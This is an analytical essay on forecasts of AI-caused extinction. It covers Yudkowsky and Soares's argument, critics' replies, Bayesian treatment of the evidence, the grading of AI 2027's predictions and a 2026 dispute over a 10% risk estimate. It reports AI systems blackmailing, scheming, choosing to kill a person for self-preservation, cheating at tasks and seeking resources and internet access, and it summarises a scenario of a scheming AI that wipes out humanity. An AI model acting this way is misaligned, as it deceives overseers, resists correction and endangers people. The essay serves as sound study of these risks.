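The case for premise 2 starts from how engineers make AI. A modern system contains hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. For each training example, a procedure called gradient descent works out whether raising or lowering each number slightly would have made the right answer more probable, then nudges the number in that direction. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring, but not the goals that form inside the system, which they mostly cannot read. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food. An observer who knew that could have predicted a taste for fat and sugar, but would have struggled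 to predict that people would prefer them frozen, as ice cream. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, mostly accepts the comparison, but doubts that an AI would be creative enough to invent such new options for itself.

Premise 3 does not require the AI to hate anyone, because people use resources that the AI could use for other things, and they might build a rival superintelligence.

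Premise 5 explains why Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect ordinary trial and error to solve the problem. As long as an AI is too weak to kill everyone, engineers can test and correct it. Once it is strong enough, their methods must work the first time, in conditions they could not test beforehand. The book compares this to a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve for repairs. Adler's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its designers had not perfectly anticipated the conditions it would meet. The lander cost more than a hundred million dollars, but a space agency can pay for another. He adds that an alarm for catching a disobedient AI early would also have to work the first time.

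Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people would solve the alignment problem if they could survive enough failures. They hope that humanity will build superintelligence one day, but for now they want a treaty to stop anyone from trying.

Some premises contribute more than others to Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. Premise 1 is only a condition, so doubts about the pace of AI progress do not affect the forecast. Premise 4 is almost true by definition if a superintelligence is smarter than all of humanity together, though some people still reject it. Adler mentions the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who expects an AI to escape from a laboratory and do significant damage but doubts that such intelligence would enable it to cause extinction.

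Near-certainty therefore depends mainly on premises 2, 3 and 5. Quirk, who liked much of the book, agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to, or that it would refuse to serve its creators. To be 95% sure of extinction once premise 1 is met, a person must give the other four premises an average probability of nearly 99%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. If the average is 67%, the probability of extinction is 20%.

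### Predicting the end without the path

The book's introduction distinguishes "hard calls" from "easy calls", and Yudkowsky and Soares think that extinction is an easy call, although how it would happen is a hard one. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later. Any particular lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, although nobody knows which numbers will win. Similarly, a person who plays chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human, can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves.

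In each of these examples, people understand the process well, and it ends the same way from almost any starting point. Heat flows from the water into the ice whatever the molecules are doing. A lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49 has about 14 million equally likely combinations. Stockfish has beaten people in a great many games.

An outcome can also look inevitable to someone who misunderstands the process. Bacteria in a closed dish will run out of food no matter how few there are at first. Ehrlich reasoned about people in much the same way, but people can grow more food and decide to have fewer children.

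Even if few of a superintelligence's possible goals leave room for human beings, a good outcome need not be as unlikely as winning the lottery, because training does not draw goals at random. Of the 141 trillion possible ten-letter strings, only tens of thousands are English words, yet a competent typist trying to type a ten-letter word nearly always produces one. One cannot infer the probability of a good outcome from the share of possible outcomes that are good without knowing how the process selects among them.

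Yudkowsky and Soares have a better version of the argument, which allows for this. Training selects for behaviour, and many different goals could make an AI behave in a friendly way during training. They think most of those goals would lead to disaster once the AI had the power to pursue them fully. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that friendly behaviour proves friendly goals. To show that extinction is nearly certain, though, they would also have to show that training nearly always produces one of the disastrous goals, and nobody understands training well enough to show that or to rule it out.

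The chess example supports only premise 4. Stockfish beats people because its programmers built it to win. Its record shows that a much stronger player wins a contest, but not that a superintelligence would be in a contest with humanity.

Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed what he found. The predictions that came true include that chess programs would learn not to throw away their queens and that AI would be able to predict how some proteins fold. One prediction failed. Anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her airliner broke up over Czechoslovakia in 1972, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a ray of hope. The successes don't show that Yudkowsky and Soares are good at recognising easy calls, because they already knew the answers when they chose most of the examples.

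### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the case rests on analogies and stories. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics expect this work to destroy the world. In the chapter meant to establish premise 2, they found more than 2,000 words of fiction, about two alien creatures and an imaginary AI company, and effectively no empirical research. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not fully explain some premises, and finds the book less coherent than their earlier writings. Some readers have replied that critics should answer the best version of the argument, wherever it appears. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement,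 that they wrote the book to cover the entire core argument, so it is fair to judge them by it.

Barnett and colleagues think the comparison with evolution fails. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which hold far less information than its brain and none of what it learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly, so it is more like a child's learning than like evolution. What children learn is often predictable. For example, if everybody around a child thinks lending money at interest is immoral, the child will very probably grow up to think so too.

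A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that engineers have less control than this suggests. They can change every number in the network, but they steer all of them with a fairly simple scoring rule, which they choose largely by trial and error. Training does shape a network much more directly than evolution shapes a brain, but engineers can use that access only as well as they can specify what they want. The comparison with evolution shows that selection can produce surprising goals, but not how often gradient descent will do so.

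The book's supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour in real AI systems as evidence for "alien drives". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic constructed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated at programming tasks. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". An update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and chatbots drove some users into delusions and suicide. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is rare and looks human. Blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human faults, which a system trained on human writing might well pick up. The list is evidence against the rival theory that Yudkowsky and Soares chose for comparison, that AI is easy to make nice, but only weak evidence that the drives are alien rather than human. The difference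 may not matter much for safety, since, as another commenter pointed out, a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences could also be a disaster. But premise 2 would then need a different defence from the one in the book.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory makes no distinctive predictions about what happens before extinction. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and almost nobody catches it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence, because its makers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning could explain away any good behaviour. Home-made cookies that a coworker brings to the office might be poisoned, but nobody should believe they are without a specific reason.

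Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would be falsified if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and people lived on safely beside it. But nobody could use that test to decide whether to build one, because the result would come only after it was built.

Defenders of the book make two replies. The first is that both sides expect weak systems to behave well. An AI that cannot win has nothing to gain by rebelling, and its makers can correct whatever they notice, so the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. This prediction follows from premises 4 and 5, so it wasn't invented to fit the evidence.

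The other reply is that a structural argument can be sound without a trial. An engineer can know that a bridge will collapse under a certain load without driving lorries onto it. This is true, but the engineer relies on measurements of steel and on a theory that has predicted the behaviour of thousands of other bridges. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that explains how training produces goals and has passed tests on existing systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a trial of an unfriendly superintelligence.

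### How much good behaviour can show

Bayes' rule shows how much this disagreement about evidence matters. Suppose that AI had a 90% chance of behaving as well as it has so far if the grim view is right, and a 95% chance if the hopeful view is right. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Someone who began at even odds moves to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) = 48.6%

A person who began at 95% moves to 94.7%, and one who began at 20% moves to 19.1%. On these figures, years of good behaviour hardly change anyone's forecast and don't justify either side's confidence. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten would take about 43 independent pieces of such evidence. A million friendly conversations with the same chatbot don't count as a million independent pieces, because they all come from the same training.

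The cookies are likewise weak evidence of kindness, because a friendly colleague and a patient poisoner would both bring them. People eat them because they have known many colleagues, hardly any of whom poisoned anyone. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, so the example doesn't settle the dispute over how likely bad goals were to begin with.

The result depends on the 90% figure, which Barnett and colleagues would dispute. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way. If the pessimistic view implied only a 30% chance of that, someone who started at even odds should lower their confidence in it to 24%. Forecasters could settle such disputes by stating these probabilities in advance, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that one's theory had allowed for the result.

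In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post marking the book's anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and to gain resources and internet access. This makes the November 2025 remark that people rarely catch AI plotting less reassuring, though these agents were not plotting to kill everyone. The grim view predicts such conduct, since resources help with almost any goal. But Barnett and colleagues had also named cheating for reward among the most plausible future risks, because AI systems already did it. If the incidents were twice as likely if the grim view is true as if it is false, they would raise a person's estimate from 48.6% to about 65%, a large change but still far from near-certainty.

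Other observations would separate the views better, because the two sides should give them very different probabilities. Researchers could secretly train an unwanted goal into a model and see whether other researchers, who know only that something is wrong, can find it. They could also try to predict, from a model's training alone, what it will do in a situation quite unlike that training, where it has more power than before. If training produces unpredictable goals, these attempts should keep failing, whereas Barnett and colleagues should expect them to succeed.

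A third test, which concerns premise 5, is whether a repair made in one generation of AI still holds in a more capable one. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between AI that people can correct and AI that can kill them. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar stage in which people can find and repair faults. As evidence that this works, they cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models much more controllable by releasing them, noticing problems and correcting them. Suppose the chance that a repair holds in the next generation is 90% on the hopeful view and 30% on the grim view. If the outcomes were independent, three successes in a row would favour the hopeful view by 27 to 1, and three failures would favour the grim view by 343 to 1.

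These tests become less informative if an AI can tell it is being tested. It would then have a reason to behave well whatever its goals, so both views would predict that it passes. Researchers may learn most from systems too weak to pretend, but they would still need a reason to think the results apply to stronger ones.

### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

Some critics also question Yudkowsky's reliability as a forecaster. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual molecules, would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In 2001 Yudkowsky also expected his own small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged people's trust in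 Yudkowsky. He decided to publish after Yudkowsky claimed in a 2022 post, "Death with Dignity", that everyone was virtually certain to die soon. Garfinkel thought this view was wrong and would be damaging if many people adopted it. He was struck that the post had so much influence when it contained hardly any arguments.

Yudkowsky has answered complaints about his early work by disowning it. On his website he asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That is reasonable for his opinions, since he was about 20 and later publicly changed his mind about how dangerous AI would be. It does less to restore trust in his confidence, because in both failed forecasts he was too sure of a theoretical argument about a technology nobody had built, and he is again very sure of such an argument. The book avoids one of his earlier mistakes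 by giving no date.

Yudkowsky has had successes too. In a blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the computer scientist Aaronson writes that he failed to see as far ahead as they did, and that the least he can do is change his views accordingly. They took the prospect of very capable AI seriously when most experts did not, which is evidence of good judgement about premise 1, but much weaker evidence of good judgement about the goals such an AI would have.

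Some admirers also credit Yudkowsky with foreseeing that AI would cheat to get its reward. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues showed that others had noticed this earlier. In 1998 two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to go round in circles. In 2004 a Lego robot that earned points for staying on a track drove back and forth along the same straight stretch. Yudkowsky may still have seen more clearly than others what such failures could lead to.

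This record should matter a lot to anyone who expects doom because Yudkowsky does, but much less to someone who has followed the argument and checked its premises. Shariatmadari likewise allows that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

### Why careful readers disagree

Timothy Gowers had long avoided the subject before he read the book in the autumn of 2026. He reports that another mathematician gave him a copy at a conference dinner, and that he finished it within 24 hours. He found it better than reviews had led him to expect, and useful for organising his thoughts. He had already joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, which Jacob Tsimerman founded after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Gowers joined because he did not know how worried he should be. Having read the book, he says he is still far too uncertain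 to argue for any particular view of the risk.

Other sympathetic readers are also less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. One, in a *Book Review* on a forum for such debates, would add "probably" to the title's claim that everyone dies. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review*, describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused, and reports that Yudkowsky's institute offered him "moral clarity" when he asked why he should fund it. Adler does not share the pair's certainty but thinks even a 1% or 2% chance of extinction would be outlandish to tolerate. Quirk would not build superintelligence whether the chance was 10%, 50% or 90%. These readers agree with much of Yudkowsky and Soares's advice without accepting their forecast, so supporting a treaty does not imply thinking extinction is nearly certain.

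The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, tries to explain why thoughtful people still disagree about the size of the risk. Evidence soon convinced nearly all physicists that moving clocks run slow. By contrast, he sees people change their minds about details of AI risk but rarely about its size. He first blamed poor work, but later concluded that the subject itself makes good arguments hard to produce, for three reasons.

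The most convincing argument for expecting extinction would be a detailed, workable plan for causing it, which nobody should publish. A strong enough argument would also be self-defeating, because people would act to prevent the extinction it predicted. And any method of killing everyone that a human can describe in full doesn't need superhuman intelligence, so nobody can describe the most worrying methods. Nielsen points out that these three obstacles to a decisive argument would exist whether or not the danger was real. Without decisive arguments, he thinks, people tend to follow their friends, their interests or their first impressions.

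These obstacles excuse some of the vagueness in the book, which includes a long story about a fictional AI called Sable that kills everyone. Quirk found the story weak because a reader who finds flaws in one scenario may think the whole argument has failed. For the reasons Nielsen gives, it is unreasonable to demand a precise account of how a superintelligence would win. But premises 2 and 5 concern how training forms goals and whether repairs last, and researchers can publish detailed evidence about both without helping anyone build a weapon. The obstacles therefore do not excuse the gap that Barnett and colleagues complain about most.

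Nielsen is worried about superintelligence himself, though partly for a reason that does not depend on the AI's goals. He asks people to imagine an all-knowing oracle that can say whether there is a cheap and simple recipe for destroying the world. He has noticed that whether people find such a recipe plausible or inconceivable affects how they think about AI. His example is Ice-9, a crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. The fact that Ice-9 has not formed by accident in the oceans shows only that it is unlikely to form by chance, and somebody could still design it. If such recipes exist, and a superintelligence can find them, safety depends on nobody ever getting one from it and using it. A person who rejects premise 2 may therefore still have grounds for a high forecast.

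Yet he also sees "a type of hubris in pessimism". People who don't know of a solution easily come to believe that there isn't one, as many did about population growth in his youth. He dislikes p(doom) for a related reason. The outcome depends on choices people have yet to make, but he has heard employees of AI companies quote their number as if they had no part in those choices. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this fault, because their title is a conditional forecast and they urge people to prevent the condition from being met.

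### From 20% to 95%

A forecast of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. Moving from 20% to 95% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 76.

A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identified three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Someone who regards all three as open has good reason to take the danger seriously and could defend a 20% chance of extinction. To defend 95%, they would need bad answers to all three. Researchers would need a theory of how training forms goals, one that had correctly predicted surprising failures in many existing systems. They would also need to find that repairs regularly stop working as AI becomes more capable, and that no serious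 but survivable failure would make people stop along the way.

The forecaster also has to allow for unnoticed flaws in the argument. Suppose extinction is certain if the argument is sound and has a 20% chance if it is not. If there is a 50% chance that the argument is sound, the forecast is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. To reach 95%, the forecaster must be about 94% sure that the argument is sound. That is a lot of confidence in an untested argument that many well-informed people have studied and rejected.

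A low forecast also needs support. To move from 20% to 1%, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 in favour of safety. On the figures above, the good behaviour of AI so far provides a ratio of about 1.06.

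## AI 2027, a catastrophe scenario with dates

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive, but in April 2025 a group with similar fears published a forecast with dates that readers can check. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI outdoes humans at every mental task by December 2027. It gives figures for revenue, computing power and test scores along the way.

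Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting contest, Thomas Larsen, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, and Romeo Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo had published a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he correctly predicted that AI would reason step by step in text, that the United States would restrict chip exports and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists the earlier scenario's mistakes, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

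The five wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends. After that, the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which they considered much harder to predict. They thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than they described.

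In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to build better AI agents. China steals one of its models in February 2027. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March, a superhuman AI researcher by August and superintelligence by December. By September its best model, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is willing to scheme against the company. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026).

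### The most likely year and the middle estimate

According to the notes to *AI 2027*, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match humans across the board, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. A forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and smaller chances to each later year. 2027 is then the most likely year, but the event has an 80% chance of coming later, and the median is 2030 or after. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that things would go at least that quickly.

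If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that would therefore be only weak evidence against the authors' forecasts. It would raise the odds favoring a forecaster who gave superintelligence by then a 2% chance over one who gave it 20% by a factor of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a firm prediction, and the scenario partly invited this reading by leaving its authors' medians in a footnote until November 2025. FutureSearch's *AI 2027*, from a forecasting company that contributed to the project, also gave less weight to early dates than the scenario's authors did.

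### What came early, late or not at all

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events that the scenario fits into 13 months would take 20. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note in July raising the figure to about 75%. A month later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them.

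The table combines these gradings with two figures for late 2026 from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Prediction | Predicted date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | Mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% | Late |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Four months late |
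| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | Late 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| Leader 3 to 9 months ahead of American rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months | Wrong |
| AI starts to automate coding | Early 2026 | It did | On time |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August | Missed |
| Leading company secure against top criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic were not | Missed |
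| Leading company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Early |
| AI reliably does coding tasks of three working weeks | End of 2026 | Perhaps six hours | Late |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | | Not yet due |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | | Not yet due |

The row on coding tasks deserves the most attention, because the authors used that trend to date the superhuman coder. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. In February this was on pace, but the predicted curve then steepened. Three working weeks is 120 hours, and Todd's forecast of about six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. AI would then end the year a factor of 20 short. At one doubling every four months, it would need another 17 months to catch up.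 (The measurement also gets harder as AI improves, so the shortfall is uncertain.)

The clearest misses concern how people would respond. AI 2027 predicted that China's government would concentrate its AI effort and that American companies would tighten their security, and neither had happened by August. Its authors say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. These misses matter because the race with China is one of the main reasons OpenBrain takes risks in the story.

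The overall percentage also hides large differences between measures. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted by then. The reply was that revenue, a sign of real usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. Both points are fair, and they show how much the grade depends on the measures, which the authors chose themselves. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models against events.

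### Corrections to the timeline model

Critics of the original model objected to how it extended the trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete. If each doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take about 26 months, and an infinite number take only 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months. A model with such a curve predicts that AI will handle tasks of any length by a fixed date, so its forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve and little on the task length that full automation of coding requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the method's weaknesses "huge", partly because people disagree strongly about how much the trend will bend.

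The AI Futures Project also corrected a graph that had shown the wrong curve. Progress up to early 2026 was 1.04 times as fast as on a central curve from the actual model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve. In July 2025 the group made its median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. That December it replaced the model with the one in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it forecast less help from AI before then.

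The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

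Forecasters can reasonably move their dates earlier or later, but these dates have shifted by a year or more every few months, so no single one is reliable.

### The update of November 2026

The largest move came on 10 November 2026, after METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on a combined index of test scores until October 2025 and about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

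From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have, since 80% of the extra speed of 0.9 is 0.72. They concluded that reality was now five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

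The conclusion is sensitive to METR's guess. In AI 2027, AI makes research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. AI 2027 attributes about half of all progress to algorithms, so overall progress becomes roughly 1.45 times as fast. If the true acceleration were 1.5, at the bottom of METR's interval, and AI caused only half of it, the speed-up from AI would be 1.25 and reality would still be behind the story. METR also redacted its evidence that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, so outsiders cannot check that claim.

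The update also counts against the authors' own model. Three months earlier, its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. The authors responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. That estimate relies on the few runs that were least likely under the model, and the authors could not explain at the time why the model had failed. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

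Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read blog on AI, agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are now overreacting because they had ignored earlier evidence. He thinks any sensible plan must also work if no superhuman researcher exists by the end of 2027.

### Todd's comparison

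Most other forecasters had expected slower progress than Kokotajlo and his colleagues. Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

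As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, but he reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

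These errors all arose because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and forecasters did not know whether that would last. Todd says he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone who assumed the faster trend would continue would have beaten most people on nearly every test, so the many misses are only a few independent pieces of evidence. Forecasters sometimes guessed too high. In a survey about 2025, they expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model got 81%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

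### From capable AI to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe from very capable AI is the product of two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe, given such AI)

Todd's comparison and the grading of *AI 2027* are evidence about the first factor. Suppose they persuade two people to raise their estimate of it from 30% to 80%. If one person puts the second factor at 25% and the other puts it at 1%, the first person's forecast rises from 7.5% to 20% and the second's from 0.3% to 0.8%. Both forecasts nearly triple, but one is still 25 times the other.

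Accuracy about capabilities can't show which of the two is right, because hopeful people made similar predictions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of superintelligence and a "glorious future", and Todd finds that company leaders were among the more accurate forecasters. The scenario's two endings also start from roughly the same premises, so every prediction that has come due so far fits both the ending in which people survive and the one in which they die.

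The pace of progress can also affect the second factor, if early arrival leaves less time to prepare. A person might put the risk at 15% if very capable AI is likely to come in the 2040s, and at 25% if it is likely to come in 2027. The same news then raises the forecast from 4.5% (0.3 × 15%) to 20% (0.8 × 25%). To justify the increase from 15% to 25%, the person needs an argument about how much the extra years would help.

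Evidence about the second factor would concern what AI systems want, whether people can tell, and what people do when they find out. Kokotajlo and colleagues name one useful test in advance. In their story, AI stops reasoning in written language in 2027 and starts to think in long strings of numbers that people can't read. They say the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the systems that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English.

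Researchers could also test whether honesty carries over to questions that trainers can't check. Agent-3, an earlier model in the story, is honest about machine learning tasks, where researchers can catch a lie, but otherwise tells people what they want to hear. To test a real model, researchers could train it to be honest on questions with known answers, then ask it other questions whose answers only the researchers know. A company's response to bad results would also be evidence, since humanity's survival in the story depends on whether OpenBrain stops when it learns about Agent-4.

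The scenario has almost no track record on these matters yet. Its account of how training shapes AI was already true when it came out, as the authors admit. They predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but Grok's "MechaHitler" episode may have proved them too optimistic. The case is doubtful because users had partly prompted the episode. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues write that companies are "not on track" to align a superhuman researcher. That may be true, but METR's figures on the speed of progress are not evidence for or against it.

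### What the details add

In the race ending, AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. This much detail can make catastrophe seem more likely than it is, because of the conjunction fallacy. If an AI catastrophe has a 20% chance, and each of these three details has a 30% chance given the catastrophe and the details before it, then the scene as written has a chance of 0.2 × 0.3³, or about 0.5%. The 20% is the better measure of the danger, and a reader who finds the drones far-fetched has little reason to lower it.

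Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, suspects that lurid endings are also appealing in themselves. He points out that one of the same group's later scenarios, in which humanity simply stops building such AI, gets only a few short paragraphs. He doesn't judge whether the catastrophe is likely, and people's enjoyment of a story isn't evidence either way.

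Details make a forecast easier to check only if they come due while somebody can still check them. If the prediction about the chemical spray comes true, nobody will be left to score it. But checks of the figures for revenue, security and coding have already found errors, and the figures also give opponents specific claims to dispute. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that by July 2027 AI would let developers make polished video games in a month. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's list, says that they won't be able to make games of even 2025 quality that quickly.

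## The dispute of autumn 2026 over a ten per cent chance of extinction

In September 2026 an estimate of the risk from AI reached a far larger audience than the specialists who usually argue about AI timelines. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He thought it more than 10% likely that AI would wipe out humanity in the coming ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

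Hubinger's forecast is more specific than most because it names an event and a deadline, September 2036. But "more than 10%" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 90%. He called the risk from present models low and worried about AI that builds smarter versions of itself, though GDN Online points out that he did not explain how people would die. His colleague Samuel Marks gave no probability and spoke more loosely of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

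The number was already familiar, since Hinton had been saying 10% to 20% for years. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes the uproar partly to Coxon's post, which drew more than 110 million views, and partly to the timing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, so many people took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or an advertisement. To others, it was like hearing an aircraft maker's head of safety say that the next generation of planes had a one in ten chance of catastrophe. Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones had cited Hubinger in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI.

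Axios thought it reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does. Insiders do know more about what the next models can do. But Hubinger himself says the danger lies in systems that nobody has built yet, and insiders have less of an advantage in judging those.

### Pinker against Alexander

On 20 September Scott Alexander, annoyed by Steven Pinker's posts about AI risk, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), arguing that such contests reward clever put-downs. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), and in November Pinker answered at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

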